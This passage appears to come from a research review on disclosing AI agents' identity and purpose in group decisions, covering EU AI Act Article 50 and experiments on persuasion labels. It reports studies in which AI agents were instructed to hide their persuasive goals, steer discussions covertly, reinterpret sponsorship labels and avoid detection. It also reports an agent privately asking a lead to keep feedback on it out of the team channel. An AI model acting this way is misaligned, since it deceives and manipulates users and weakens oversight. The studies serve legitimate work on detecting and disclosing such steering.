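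More agents did not always change more minds. Five agents produced no significant shift in opinion compared with one, and Song and colleagues suggest that some people felt pushed and resisted. An interface that measured only changes of opinion would miss people who felt pressure but did not change their minds.

Agreement among AIs can also be useful evidence. In *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), people made 50 predictions each, about someone's income, whether a defendant would reoffend or whether a person on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. They gave a first answer, saw advice from one, three or five AIs and then gave a final answer. Each AI was right 70 per cent of the time, but the AIs made different mistakes, so unanimous advice deserved more trust than advice from a single AI.

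The number of advisers made little consistent difference to how much people relied on them. Whether the advisers agreed mattered much more. The results with three AIs were as follows.

| Prediction | Kept a correct answer when most AIs were wrong: unanimous AIs → one dissenter | Switched to the correct answer when most AIs were right: unanimous AIs → one dissenter |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% → 60% | 90% → 46% |
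| Reoffending | 42% → 75% | 54% → 31% |
| Speed dating | 32% → 65% | 59% → 37% |

A single dissenting AI made people much better at resisting bad advice and much worse at accepting good advice. This is a problem for the fourth step of the argument for disclosure, which requires people's scrutiny to be selective. But Tsuchiya and Baba did not choose when the AIs disagreed, and the AIs probably disagreed more often on difficult cases, so the dissent may not account for the whole difference. People also reported feeling little pressure from the AIs, so many may have followed a unanimous panel because they thought it was probably right.

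The order in which agents agree can also matter. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives*, had 127 people discuss questions with three agents. In one condition, all three opposed the participant from the start. In another, only one did. In a third, one opposed the participant at first and the other two joined it later. On factual questions, people changed their opinions fastest and most when all three agents opposed them from the start. When the agents changed sides one at a time, people grew more confident towards the end. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, suggest that gradual agreement can feel like accumulating evidence even when there is no new information. Some participants instead became suspicious when an agent switched sides without explanation.

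An agent can also influence people by appearing to be in the same position as they are. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki and Inaba, 2025), an AI tried to persuade 480 people to eat better. Most of them shared the chat with Yuu, a companion labelled as a dialogue agent that was supposedly also deciding whether to accept the advice. When Yuu gave in halfway through, people's own acceptance rose sharply in the same round, but they did not end up significantly more persuaded than people who had no companion. The clearer effect was that people changed their attitudes less when Yuu never gave in than when they talked to the persuader alone.

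A single agent can be influential too if it gives reasons. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, gave people moral dilemmas along with answers that went against common moral views. Some people heard the answers from six actors posing as participants on a video call. Others heard them from a single synthetic voice that they believed was an AI. On an index where lower scores mean more conformity, the average was 1.12 with the actors and 1.56 with the synthetic voice when it gave only answers. When the voice added a sentence or two of justification, the average fell to 1.23, close to the average with the actors. People could assess these justifications, so it would be wrong to treat all of that influence as undue.

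None of these experiments included a condition in which the agents passed as human, so they cannot show whether disclosure reduced the pressure. They do show that agents still have a good deal of influence on people who know they are talking to AIs. To judge a majority, people also need to know whether its members reached their views independently, and an "AI" tag leaves that out. Tsuchiya and Baba's advisers made different errors, so their agreement was informative, but Song and colleagues' agents took turns reading from one list of arguments, so agreement among three of them was no more informative than the view of one.

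Lee and Lee propose that interfaces show whether agents share tools, memory or sources, and point out when they are recycling the same evidence. They also suggest asking people to pause and reflect when a discussion converges quickly. This would add friction, and they recommend it mainly for important decisions. They have not tested either idea. Reddit's label identifies each account separately and doesn't show shared resources or recycled evidence. If the Zurich researchers had registered all their accounts, each would have had its own "[App]" label, but a member who met three of them in one thread could still have counted them as three separate opinions.

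## Labels that state an agent's identity and labels that state its purpose

Reddit's "[App]" label is the company's own policy, but since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required most AI systems that talk to people to identify themselves as AI. It largely does not require them to disclose what someone has told them to achieve. In the week before the requirement took effect, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested an identity label modelled on it against a label that also stated the AI chatbot's purpose. Only the label that included the purpose made the chatbot less persuasive.

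### What Article 50 requires

Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act requires providers to design any AI system intended to interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI. A provider is a company or other body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and releases it under its own name. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a company that builds an agent for its own staff also counts as a provider.

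An organisation that only uses an AI system in its work is a deployer. This duty does not apply to deployers, though they have others under Article 50, such as labelling deepfakes. If the company in the supplier chat had bought its agent from a software firm, that firm would have to make sure the agent identified itself. The purchasing department, which wrote the instructions, would have no duty under this paragraph to reveal them.

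Providers can choose the form of the notice. The guidelines suggest a greeting in the first message, a badge that stays on screen or a spoken sentence at the start of a call. A line in the terms and conditions, an invisible watermark or a vague name such as "assistant" is not enough. One prominent notice before the first interaction is usually sufficient, but the European Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, such as financial advice or conversations with children. An agent must also disclose that it is an AI when someone asks.

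There are two exceptions. The first covers systems that the law authorises for detecting, preventing, investigating or prosecuting crime, unless the public uses them to report crimes. The second covers cases where the use of AI would be obvious to a person who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". The Commission wants to limit the second to cases that leave almost no doubt, but one of its examples is an internal assistant for trained staff who know they are using AI for work such as procurement.

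The agent in the supplier chat might therefore need no label. That is reasonable if the aim is to stop people mistaking software for a colleague, but Hanna could know that the agent is an AI without knowing that it favours Brock.

National authorities can fine a company that breaks the rules up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

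The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the AI Act in July to postpone one part of Article 50, the duty to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video so that software can detect them. Providers of systems already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The EU did not postpone the duty to tell people that they are talking to an AI.

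### One person's agent in a group chat

Suppose Owen brings his own agent into the supplier chat to argue for Brock. Owen knows it is an AI, but the other three may not. Under the guidelines, if an agent is reasonably likely to interact with people other than its user, the provider should build it to identify itself to them as well. Each person must get the notice by their first interaction with the agent. If Hanna joins at message 20, an introduction in message 1 doesn't cover her, but a badge on every message would.

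The European Commission also expects agents to disclose "the person on whose behalf they are acting". A notice might then read "AI assistant, acting for Owen" or, in the original example, "acting for Purchasing". This is more useful than a bare "AI" tag because it prompts the colleagues to wonder what Purchasing wants, though it doesn't state what that is. The Commission's expectation may be open to challenge, since Article 50 itself refers only to informing people that they are interacting with an AI system.

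The duty is harder to apply to members who read but rarely write. It probably covers Tomas, because the guidelines define interaction by the capacity for a two-way exchange and he could reply to the agent at any time. It does not cover decision-support tools whose output people can see but not respond to. A program that only posted summaries on a shared screen might need no identity notice, even though the agent's summary was the message that pressured Tomas.

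The duty also stops when a person passes on the agent's words. If Owen reads his agent's argument, checks it properly and posts it himself, the others are interacting with Owen. The same applies when Tomas repeats anything he learned in a private channel. The Commission adds that a provider can't escape the duty merely because a human could have reviewed the messages.

Article 50 of the AI Act might not have required disclosure in the Zurich experiment on Reddit, even if it had applied at the time. The researchers reviewed the AI's comments before posting them. The Act also excludes systems developed and used solely for scientific research, and the Commission's example is a study testing whether people can tell an AI from a human in conversation. Research ethics rules still apply to such studies.

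US state laws divide the responsibility differently. California's 2018 bot law applies to whoever uses the bot. It prohibits misleading people about the bot's artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Unlike Article 50, the law depends on the user's purpose, but the user can comply by disclosing only that the account is a bot, without stating that purpose. The law covers public-facing websites and apps, so a private company chat would probably fall outside it. Utah's 2024 law on generative AI required many businesses to disclose the AI only when a customer asked, with stricter rules for some regulated occupations.

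### An experiment with both labels

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr recruited 1,500 adults in the UK between 26 and 31 July 2026. Each participant rated one of 60 policies on three scales from 0 to 100, which the researchers averaged. Participants then exchanged two to six rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for the policy, and rated it again. The researchers framed the conversation as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. They told the chatbot to persuade people with facts and evidence and to keep that goal secret.

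Everyone talked to the same chatbot, and its server never received data on which label each person had seen. Only the survey page differed between groups. People in the two labelled groups first saw a card, which they had to keep open for at least ten seconds, and then a banner above and below the chat.

| Group | Card before the chat | Banner during the chat | Average shift towards the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
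| No label (509 people) | None | None | 12.6 points |
| Identity label (494) | "AI-generated content", with a statement that the conversation partner "is an AI chatbot, not a person" | "AI-generated content — you are chatting with an AI chatbot." | 13.1 points |
| Identity and intent label (497) | The same card, plus "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion", the position it would argue for and its instructions | "AI-generated content — this AI chatbot is instructed to change your opinion." | 6.3 points |

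The longer card also told people that the chatbot had been instructed not to reveal that it was trying to persuade them, and that it would use facts, evidence, data and expert opinions.

The identity label made almost no difference. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimated its effect at 0.06 points, after adjusting for people's starting opinions and the policy they discussed. A small or noisy experiment can easily miss a real effect, so they also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data can rule out any effect large enough to matter.

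Before collecting the data, the researchers had set the limit at 3.7 points in either direction. They then ran two tests, one of which ruled out a reduction of 3.7 points or more and the other an increase of that size. Equivalently, the 90 per cent confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, lay entirely within the limits, from a reduction of 1.97 points to an increase of 2.08.

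The limit of 3.7 points was generous, since it is more than a quarter of the chatbot's 12.6-point effect. But the interval was much narrower than the limits, so the label is unlikely to have reduced the effect by more than about two points.

Adding the statement of intent to the identity label reduced the shift by 6.8 points (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3). Early departures don't explain the reduction, because people who saw the statement wrote an average of 3.4 messages, compared with 3.0 in the group with no label.

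The shift may be unreliable because it comes from people's own ratings, and someone who has just read that a chatbot is trying to change their opinion may not want to admit that it succeeded. However, the chat messages give some evidence of real resistance. Of the people shown the statement of intent, 15.5 per cent used a phrase that openly disagreed, such as "not convinced", about twice the share in either of the other groups.

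### Persuasion knowledge

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr explain the result with persuasion knowledge, a concept that the marketing researchers Friestad and Wright developed in 1994. Persuasion knowledge is what people know about attempts to persuade them, including who is trying, why and by what tactics. People who recognise such an attempt can take it into account when they respond. For example, a shopper who hears that a jacket "really suits you" will probably discount the compliment after remembering that the salesperson works on commission.

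A label can trigger this response only if it gives people new information. The identity label mostly did not, since 98 to 99 per cent of people in every group, including those who had seen no label, said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot. People did notice the label, as 97.8 per cent of those who saw it remembered it, although nearly 30 per cent of those with no label also wrongly remembered seeing one.

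People who saw the statement of intent recognised the persuasion attempt more than those who saw only the identity label, by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale. They also argued back more in their heads and rated the chatbot as colder and more manipulative, but they were not significantly angrier.

Even without a label, the average recognition score was about 4.6 out of 7, so many people had at least partly worked out what the chatbot was doing. The card may therefore have helped partly because of its timing. A person who realises halfway through a conversation that the chatbot is campaigning has already accepted some of its claims. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked about recognition only at the end, so they can't show when it occurred or that it caused the smaller shift.

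The explanation also leaves open whether identity labels work where people don't know what they are talking to. The Reddit users who read the Zurich comments would have learned something important from such a label. In the tangram game, people said they were less willing to adopt wording they believed came from an AI. But Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite an experiment by Boissin and colleagues (2025) in which dialogue was about equally persuasive whether people believed their partner was an AI or a human. An identity label might therefore expose an invented life story without much weakening an ordinary argument.

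### The cost to the campaign and to good arguments

The statement of intent also made people judge the campaign behind the chatbot more harshly, which the identity label did not. Compared with people who saw only the identity label, those who saw the statement rated the campaign's methods 0.34 points less acceptable on a seven-point scale and supported penalising it 0.35 points more. People showed this support by agreeing, for example, that such organisations are untrustworthy and should face public accountability.

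These differences are modest, but they give campaigns a reason not to disclose their intentions voluntarily. A campaign that does so loses persuasiveness and goodwill that a competitor can keep by saying only "this is an AI". Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest borrowing from the EU's rules on political advertising, which don't cover chatbots. The rules require advertisers to identify their adverts, name the sponsor and explain how they use any personal data to target people.

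It is less clear that people benefited from the label. The researchers used AI models to extract 12,681 factual claims from the conversations and check them against the web, and 95.7 per cent passed. The chatbot chose its facts to support one side, so people had good reason to be careful. But the label halved the influence of a mostly accurate source, and was estimated to reduce it on all 60 policies. The experiment can't show whether people rejected the chatbot's weaker arguments or discounted everything it said.

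The fourth step of the argument for disclosure holds only if people are selective about which of the chatbot's arguments they accept. A better test would give the chatbot both strong and weak arguments and measure which ones people still accepted after reading the card.

### Labels on sponsored books

A shopping experiment suggests that telling people about a commercial motive may not be enough. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular e-book readers in the US each chose an e-book from a catalogue of 5,495, expecting to receive it. The software randomly marked a fifth of the books it showed as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20 per cent of the time.

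Some people used an ordinary search page and others talked to an AI shopping agent. In one version, the agent showed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. In three other versions, the researchers instructed the agent to steer people towards the sponsored books.

| Version | People who chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
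| Neutral agent, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Persuasive agent, no disclosure | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuasive agent, warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Persuasive agent told to avoid detection | 40.7% | 9.5% |

A person's accuracy score is the share of sponsored books among those they said the system favoured, or zero if they noticed no bias. The accuracy column shows the average score.

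In the disclosed version, Salvi and colleagues warned people that the chatbot would promote some products, and they put a "Sponsored" label beside each one. The share choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower than with no disclosure, but the difference was not statistically significant. Unlike the UK equivalence test, this result doesn't rule out a sizeable effect, because the confidence interval, adjusted for the number of comparisons, ran from a fall of 15.2 points to a rise of 3.8.

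Because that interval is so wide, the two experiments contradict each other less than they first appear to. Persuasion raised the share choosing sponsored books by 34.4 points compared with the neutral agent. A 5.7-point fall would remove about a sixth of that increase, but a 15.2-point fall would remove 44 per cent, not far from the proportion that the UK intent label removed. The undisclosed version ran in January and the disclosed one in February, so the comparison also spans two rounds of data collection.

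Still, the best estimate is a small reduction, and the content of the labels may explain why. The UK card stated that the chatbot had instructions to change people's opinion, and described what it would argue for, how it would argue and what it would hide. The "Sponsored" label marked which books had commercial backing. The warning added that the chatbot would promote those books, so it also disclosed the chatbot's purpose, but in much less detail than the UK card.

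The label on a promoted book didn't show how the agent was treating the other books. Salvi and colleagues found that the agent often attached caveats to unsponsored books or gave them flat, minimal descriptions. These two tactics were more strongly associated with choosing a sponsored book than any others, including praise. The researchers didn't vary the tactics experimentally, so this is only a correlation. In the supplier chat, a "preferred supplier" badge on Brock would have the same weakness, because it wouldn't show that the agent had never asked about Brock's prices.

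The agent could also counter the label by reinterpreting it. In some conversations it presented sponsorship as a sign that a book was good or especially relevant. Any disclosure that appears in the same conversation as a persuasive agent has this problem, because the agent can offer its own interpretation of the disclosure. The UK chatbot, by contrast, didn't know about the card and couldn't respond to it.

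Salvi and colleagues suspect that people noticed the labels but didn't use them to judge the agent's recommendations. Their evidence comes from the end of the study, when people could keep the book they had chosen or take a dollar instead. The researchers then explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored and let people choose again. The share keeping their book fell by 5.0 percentage points in the labelled group, about as much as in the two groups that had talked to a persuasive agent without labels. People in the labelled group therefore seem to have learned something from the full explanation that they hadn't learned from the labels.

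The wording of the question may partly explain the low detection score, though. The survey asked whether people had noticed any "bias", and a shopper who saw an openly labelled promotion might reasonably have said no. A promoted book could also have been a good choice, because the agent selected its suggestions to match each request before the software marked one as sponsored. Most people who had decided to keep their book still kept it after the explanation.

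### What a purpose label would have to do in a group

Both experiments involved one person talking to one agent. A purpose label is more likely to help in a group because only one member needs to read it and speak up. In the UK experiment, 79.1 per cent of people who saw the statement of intent later remembered it. If four colleagues each had the same chance independently, all four would remember it about 39 per cent of the time, but at least one would remember it more than 99 per cent of the time. That member could then ask why Purchasing prefers Brock.

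Group members may not ask questions, because doing so would slow down the meeting and perhaps mean challenging the department that set up the agent. The label also doesn't reduce pressure from colleagues who have already changed their minds. Testing the label's effects would require groups that make a real decision together, with some seeing the label and others not.

The label's wording would probably matter too. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested the goal, the method and the order to hide the goal only in combination, so they can't tell which one made people resist. The order to hide the goal is the most alarming of the three. An honest facilitator would have no such order, so a card that reads "help this group decide within 30 minutes" might cause much less resistance even if the agent steered just as strongly.

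Repetition may weaken the label as well. People in the UK experiment saw the card once, in an unfamiliar setting, and couldn't skip it for ten seconds. Colleagues who use the same agent every day would soon stop reading a card that never changed. The European Commission warns providers about this "banner blindness". One possible solution is to show the card again only when someone changes the agent's instructions, so that people learn something new each time they see it.

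Finally, a purpose label can be wrong. The UK card quoted the chatbot's real instructions, but an operator could write a flattering summary instead. The audits that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr call for could compare the card with the agent's instructions and reveal omissions, such as the preference for Brock. But that comparison would not detect steering that the agent had not been instructed to do.

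## A voice agent seated at the table, beside it or in a private room

People form expectations about an agent's role from its position on the screen as well as from its label. An agent placed among the participants in a video call looks like a colleague, while one at the edge of the screen looks more like a tool. An agent in a private channel does not appear on the shared screen. Johnson and colleagues compared three such placements using Lisa, a voice agent secretly instructed to steer each discussion. When Lisa was in the call, people challenged it together but also gave it extra turns out of politeness. When they consulted it in private, they rarely noticed the steering.

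### Three places for one agent

Eighteen pairs of friends, colleagues or partners played consultants advising a fictional high school. Each pair held three video discussions of 12 to 15 minutes, using a different interface each time. They suggested signature pizzas for a school celebration, planned a course on global citizenship and decided which rooms to build first in a school on Mars. The researchers varied which interface went with which topic.

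Each person received a starting preference to argue from. One member of the pair held theirs strongly and the other was flexible. Lisa had a preference too. In the Mars discussion, for example, one person wanted science labs, the other wanted gyms and mental health spaces, and Lisa pushed for cultural and creative spaces. The pairs knew that Lisa was an AI but not that it had a preference, so they had identity disclosure without intent disclosure.

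| Interface | Where Lisa appeared | How Lisa could take part | What the pair controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundtable | At the table, as large as the people | Spoke in silences, answered when addressed, raised a hand with an audible ping | No buttons, so they could only ask it to wait or stop |
| Peripheral | Smaller, outside the table | Heard the discussion but could only raise a hand silently until someone invited it in | A button to bring Lisa to the table or send it away |
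| Breakout | Not in the shared call | Spoke to one person at a time in a private room and heard nothing from the main call | When to visit Lisa, and a button to call a partner back |

Johnson and colleagues varied the agent's "social prominence", meaning how far a group treats the agent as a participant who matters. This is also a form of disclosure, because it determines how much of the agent's part in the discussion everyone can observe. Both people hear everything Lisa says when it is at the table, while in Breakout each person hears only their own conversation with it.

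A less prominent agent isn't necessarily less influential. *Designing AI-Supported Focus Groups* (2026) warns that an AI tool in the background of a group interview can seem unobtrusive and still affect which themes people explore in depth.

### When Lisa spoke

Lisa ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Separate software kept it muted except during short speaking windows, and muted it again if a person started talking. A window opened when someone said Lisa's name, or when someone spoke within five seconds of Lisa finishing and the software classified the remark as a reply to it. In Roundtable, or in Peripheral after being invited to the table, Lisa could also speak unprompted after three seconds of silence, but no more than twice in a row.

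To decide when to raise Lisa's hand, the software drafted something for Lisa to say whenever the people paused. If Lisa had been quiet for long enough, another AI model compared the draft with the last ten turns of the conversation and raised Lisa's hand if the draft seemed relevant. The hand went down after 15 seconds if nobody responded. Once a minute, the software also prepared a suggestion that fitted both the conversation and Lisa's hidden preference.

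A raised hand gives people some warning that the agent is about to contribute and lets them choose when it speaks. It doesn't reveal what the agent will say, and in this system it could mislead. People reasonably assume that a colleague who raises a hand has a point to make, but Lisa's hand went up if the agent had not spoken for two minutes, whether or not it had anything relevant to add.

In Peripheral, most people noticed the hand and brought Lisa in sooner than they had intended. One said they were curious to hear what Lisa had to say. Showing a few words about the topic alongside the hand might have let them decide whether to wait, but Johnson and colleagues did not try this.

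### Open challenges and extra turns

When Lisa was in the shared call, people readily disagreed with it. They asked it to explain itself, discussed its biases and pointed out problems with its suggestions. The member with the strong preference usually objected first, then the other joined in. This supports the idea that one sceptic is enough to get a group to start examining what an agent says, if everyone has heard it.

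People also corrected for Lisa's effect on their partners. Lisa tended to agree with the dominant view in the conversation, usually that of the member with the strong preference. That member often responded by softening their position or drawing attention back to their partner's ideas. One said they worried that their partner would feel crowded out by "me and this AI thing". They could make this correction only because they had heard Lisa take their side.

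However, people gave Lisa some of the courtesy they would give a colleague. They invited it to speak after finishing a thought or when the conversation slowed, and they asked it to check their conclusions even when they agreed with each other. Each invitation gave Lisa another chance to argue for its preference.

Participants felt pressure to be polite partly because another person was on the call. They said they would have been blunter with Lisa in private, and one said they feared being judged by the person watching.

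Some people in Peripheral tried to win over Lisa, the agent, even after the pair had agreed with each other. In the Mars discussion, one pair asked Lisa to explain Maslow's hierarchy, a theory that people meet their survival needs before pursuing things such as creativity, and used it to argue for putting science labs first. Lisa agreed that survival came first but argued that cultural spaces were essential for long-term purpose. The pair challenged Lisa openly, but also gave it several more turns. In Roundtable, people were quicker to ignore Lisa once they agreed with each other.

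The interface also affected who came up with ideas. In Roundtable, Lisa supplied many of the new ideas and the people built on them. In Peripheral, pairs often worked out their own ideas before inviting Lisa in, so Lisa mostly reworked those ideas. Johnson and colleagues suggest that future systems set aside time for people to talk without the agent and form their own views first.

### Steering that looked like agreement

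In Breakout, pairs usually agreed on a plan and then went to their private rooms with specific questions. They seldom argued with Lisa, because anyone who disliked an answer could leave.

In the discussion of the global citizenship course, Lisa's hidden aim was to make the course teach systems thinking, which means understanding how distant parts of the world affect one another. A participant asked Lisa about cooking as a way to create kinship among students. Lisa praised the idea, said that cooking brings people together, and suggested that students learn where each ingredient comes from, for instance by tracing a spice from another part of the world to their plate. Lisa sounded as if it supported the participant's idea, but it had not really answered the question and had turned a cooking session into a lesson about global connections.

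This kind of reply could redirect the whole discussion. Another pair had agreed to base the course on cultural experiences before going to their private rooms. One member came back and said they had proposed a Japanese tea ceremony, and apparently added that Lisa had suggested linking it to trade routes and resources. The partner liked this and had also been thinking about trade, in connection with their own city. Trade then shaped the rest of the conversation.

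The partner in that pair could tell that Lisa had contributed, but neither knew that Lisa was pushing them both in the same direction. When two people come back from separate rooms with similar ideas, a group could easily mistake their agreement for independent evidence.

People also chose which of Lisa's suggestions to bring back. They left out those they considered irrelevant, but they also regularly reported only the points that helped their own side, and sometimes claimed Lisa's support when they might not have had it. In one pair, one person asked Lisa how to win their partner over, while the partner asked her for an argument that would destroy the first person's reasoning.

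The evidence that private steering went unnoticed comes from the researchers' reading of the conversations. Participants also rated how much Lisa had influenced each final decision, from 0 to 100, and the ratings did not differ significantly between the interfaces. But people can't report influence they haven't noticed. The paper doesn't report how often the final recommendations moved towards Lisa's preference, which would have been a better measure, so it is unclear which interface gave Lisa the most influence.

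### Effort, vigilance and mental load

Johnson and colleagues also asked participants about their own social loafing and epistemic vigilance. Social loafing means making less effort because someone else in the group, in this case Lisa, shares the responsibility. Epistemic vigilance means checking whether what someone says is true and reliable. The researchers analysed the two members of each pair separately.

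| Self-reported measure | Member with a strong preference | Member with a flexible preference |
|---|---|---|
| Social loafing | Lower in Roundtable than in Peripheral or Breakout | No significant difference |
| Checking whether Lisa's claims were valid | Higher in Peripheral than in Roundtable or Breakout | No significant difference |
| Looking out for Lisa's errors | Higher in Peripheral than in Breakout | No significant difference |
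| Mental load | No significant difference | Higher in Roundtable than in Peripheral |

The differences in loafing and vigilance therefore appeared only among members with strong preferences, and the difference in mental load only among flexible members. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the difference in mental load may have arisen because Lisa tended to support the dominant view, so flexible members in Roundtable had to follow what the agent said while trying not to feel outnumbered.

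They also suggest that forming a firm view before the discussion may protect people from disengaging. The data don't establish this, because a significant result for one kind of member but not the other doesn't show that the two kinds differ, and there were only 18 people of each kind.

The loafing result is particularly weak. The paper gives a p-value of 0.046 for the overall difference, but its test statistic corresponds to about 0.056, above the usual threshold of 0.05. A chart caption also differs from the text on loafing and vigilance, placing both Roundtable and Peripheral ahead of Breakout. The table above follows the text.

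According to the text, vigilance was significantly lower in Breakout than in Peripheral, but not lower than in Roundtable. The agent's presence in the shared call may therefore not, by itself, make people careful. Johnson and colleagues think people in Peripheral treated Lisa's contributions as something to inspect, perhaps because they kept reconsidering whether the agent should take part.

The cause is hard to identify because each interface changed several things at once. Breakout removed Lisa from the call, gave each person privacy and prevented Lisa from hearing the main discussion. Any of these could have affected how critically people listened. Researchers would need to change one at a time to separate their effects, for example by testing private rooms with an agent that could hear the main discussion.

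When Lisa took one person's side in a pair, the other person was outnumbered two to one. In a group of five, its support would change the balance less, but a larger group has more silent members and more private conversations to keep track of.

The participants argued for preferences that the researchers had assigned, and might have defended their own views more carefully. They also used each interface only once. *Out of sync* (2026), a five-week study of an AI teammate, points out that single sessions don't show how an agent's effects develop with repeated contact. GPT-4o is also an old model now. A newer agent might disguise its steering better, although people who have used such agents for longer might feel less obliged to be polite to them.

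### The social cost of sending an agent away

In Peripheral, pairs had a button for removing Lisa, but few used it much. After inviting Lisa in, most pairs kept it at the table for the rest of the discussion, even when visibly frustrated. Peripheral therefore worked much like Roundtable.

This was partly for convenience. Some people were confident they could manage Lisa by talking to it, and one wanted to save a click. But sending Lisa away also affected the partner, so the two often had to negotiate. One participant asked why their partner had kicked Lisa out. Another didn't want Lisa at the table but told their partner to go ahead and invite it. Johnson and colleagues conclude that people avoided using the control partly because of this friction.

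Removing the agent could do more harm in a group with a real disagreement. If Hanna removed it from the supplier chat while it was arguing for Brock, Owen could fairly suspect her of trying to silence an argument against Aldane, even if she only wanted fewer interruptions.

An agent can itself make it more awkward to correct it or turn down its suggestions. Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026), in *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, interviewed 17 people at a large technology company whose teams had an AI agent in their group chats. One said that an engineering lead told the agent in front of the team to stop talking, and the agent then privately asked the lead to keep such feedback out of the public channel. The lead was impressed, but a less senior employee might have hesitated to correct the agent again. Another interviewee complained of having to turn down a colleague after the agent proposed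 a meeting that neither of them had wanted.

Johnson and colleagues suggest letting members signal that they don't want to engage with the agent without saying so aloud. In a pair, the signal couldn't be anonymous, because the member who hadn't sent it would know that the other had. In a group of four, the agent could step back when two members privately asked it to, without revealing which two.

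They also suggest that an agent could automatically become less prominent when people stop engaging with it. Anyone who wanted it back would then have to ask, so that person would face the awkwardness, rather than the people who wanted it gone.

Participants most often chose Peripheral as their favourite interface, although they rarely sent Lisa away. Some liked just having the option. Designers should therefore be careful about treating satisfaction with a control as evidence that it protects anyone.

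### Showing the group traces of private AI use

Johnson and colleagues propose two ways to address the problems they saw in Breakout. The first is to show the group traces of members' private conversations with the agent, to discourage members from using it against one another. The second, which the argument for disclosure draws on, is to detect and display the agent's influence. This depends on reliable methods for tracing ideas back to an agent. Johnson and colleagues did not build or test either proposal.

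In a sense, Breakout already had the simplest kind of trace, because people could tell when their partner was with Lisa. Every pair also talked afterwards about what Lisa had said, but the steering still went unnoticed. So a small mark showing that Tomas is consulting the agent would probably not protect his colleagues.

A fuller trace might help. Someone reading their partner's conversation about cooking could notice that Lisa had changed the subject, because they would not be the one being praised. But they would have to read the conversation first, and Chow, Deng and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI-Induced Social Erosion* that shared AI workspaces can shift work onto colleagues, who must search a long conversation for the relevant part. The paper suggests having the AI summarise the context, but an agent that is steering the group could also steer it through the summary.

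*We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) leaves open whether shared records can help a team evaluate ideas together when its members use AI in private. Studies of visible AI use offer some clues, but none involved an agent with a hidden agenda.

People seem to feel more responsible for understanding an AI's suggestions when others can see them using it. In *Human-Human-AI Triadic Programming*, Daryanto, Wilhelm and colleagues (2026) had ten pairs of students write code together, either with one shared AI or with a personal AI each. Students rated how responsible they felt for understanding the AI's suggestions before using them, averaging 6.05 out of 7 with the shared AI and 2.60 with personal AIs. One student said they didn't want their partner to look down on them for relying on the AI.

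The students' use of the AI's code hardly changed, though. That code made up 1.4 per cent of the final code with the shared AI and 1.2 per cent with personal ones. Both figures were so low that there was little room for improvement, but the result is a reminder that people can feel responsible without acting differently.

People may also respond to visibility by relying less on AI without becoming better at judging it. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 freelance workers to categorise images. They gave an answer, saw an AI recommendation and could then revise their answer. An evaluator's feedback helped determine who would receive a better-paid contract. When workers knew the evaluator could see how often they switched to the AI's answer, they switched 26.2 per cent of the time instead of 30.5. Their accuracy fell from 79.1 to 76.4 per cent because they were no better at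 choosing when to follow the AI.

The workers had some reason to worry about appearances. When Almog later asked returning workers to evaluate one another, they penalised accepting three extra AI recommendations slightly more than getting one answer wrong. An evaluator who influences pay is more intimidating than most colleagues, and following the AI less would have been wise if it had been steering people. Still, the experiment suggests that a trace could discourage people from taking good advice as well as bad.

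Secrecy has drawbacks too. *Students' Perception Accuracy of Partners' AI Use* (2026) found that programming teams performed worse when members started with mistaken beliefs about how much their partners relied on AI. The students mostly assumed that their partners used it the way they did.

Chow and colleagues also found a possible benefit of openness when 248 US workers read short scenarios about using AI at work. The workers were 0.31 points less willing, on a five-point scale, to ask colleagues for help when the scenario had them using AI privately rather than in a shared workspace. Some said a shared workspace would prove they had already tried to solve the problem. These were intentions in imagined situations, so actual behaviour might differ.

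But people also need somewhere to try out ideas that might be wrong. One student in Daryanto and colleagues' experiment used the personal AI to check whether a thought was relevant before raising it. Tomas might want to ask the agent what a contract term means without revealing to three colleagues that he doesn't know. Some people are also embarrassed about using AI at all. One respondent in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) expected to feel ashamed of admitting it. A full transcript would expose the people who most needed help as well as those plotting against a colleague.

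People who feel watched may also move their conversations elsewhere. Several employees whom Qadri and colleagues interviewed felt that the agent was observing them, and some set up private chats without it. The agent's developers had tried to protect privacy by preventing it from using one-to-one conversations in the group chat. Some employees found this limiting, because a good project manager would use what people had said in private without repeating it. But in a group decision, an agent that did this could use information that only one member had seen to steer everyone.

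Daryanto and colleagues suggest a compromise in which members can click to share parts of a private AI conversation. Sharing the agent's exact words would make it harder to exaggerate its support, as some people in Breakout may have done. But members would still choose which parts to share, and they couldn't warn the others about steering they hadn't noticed.

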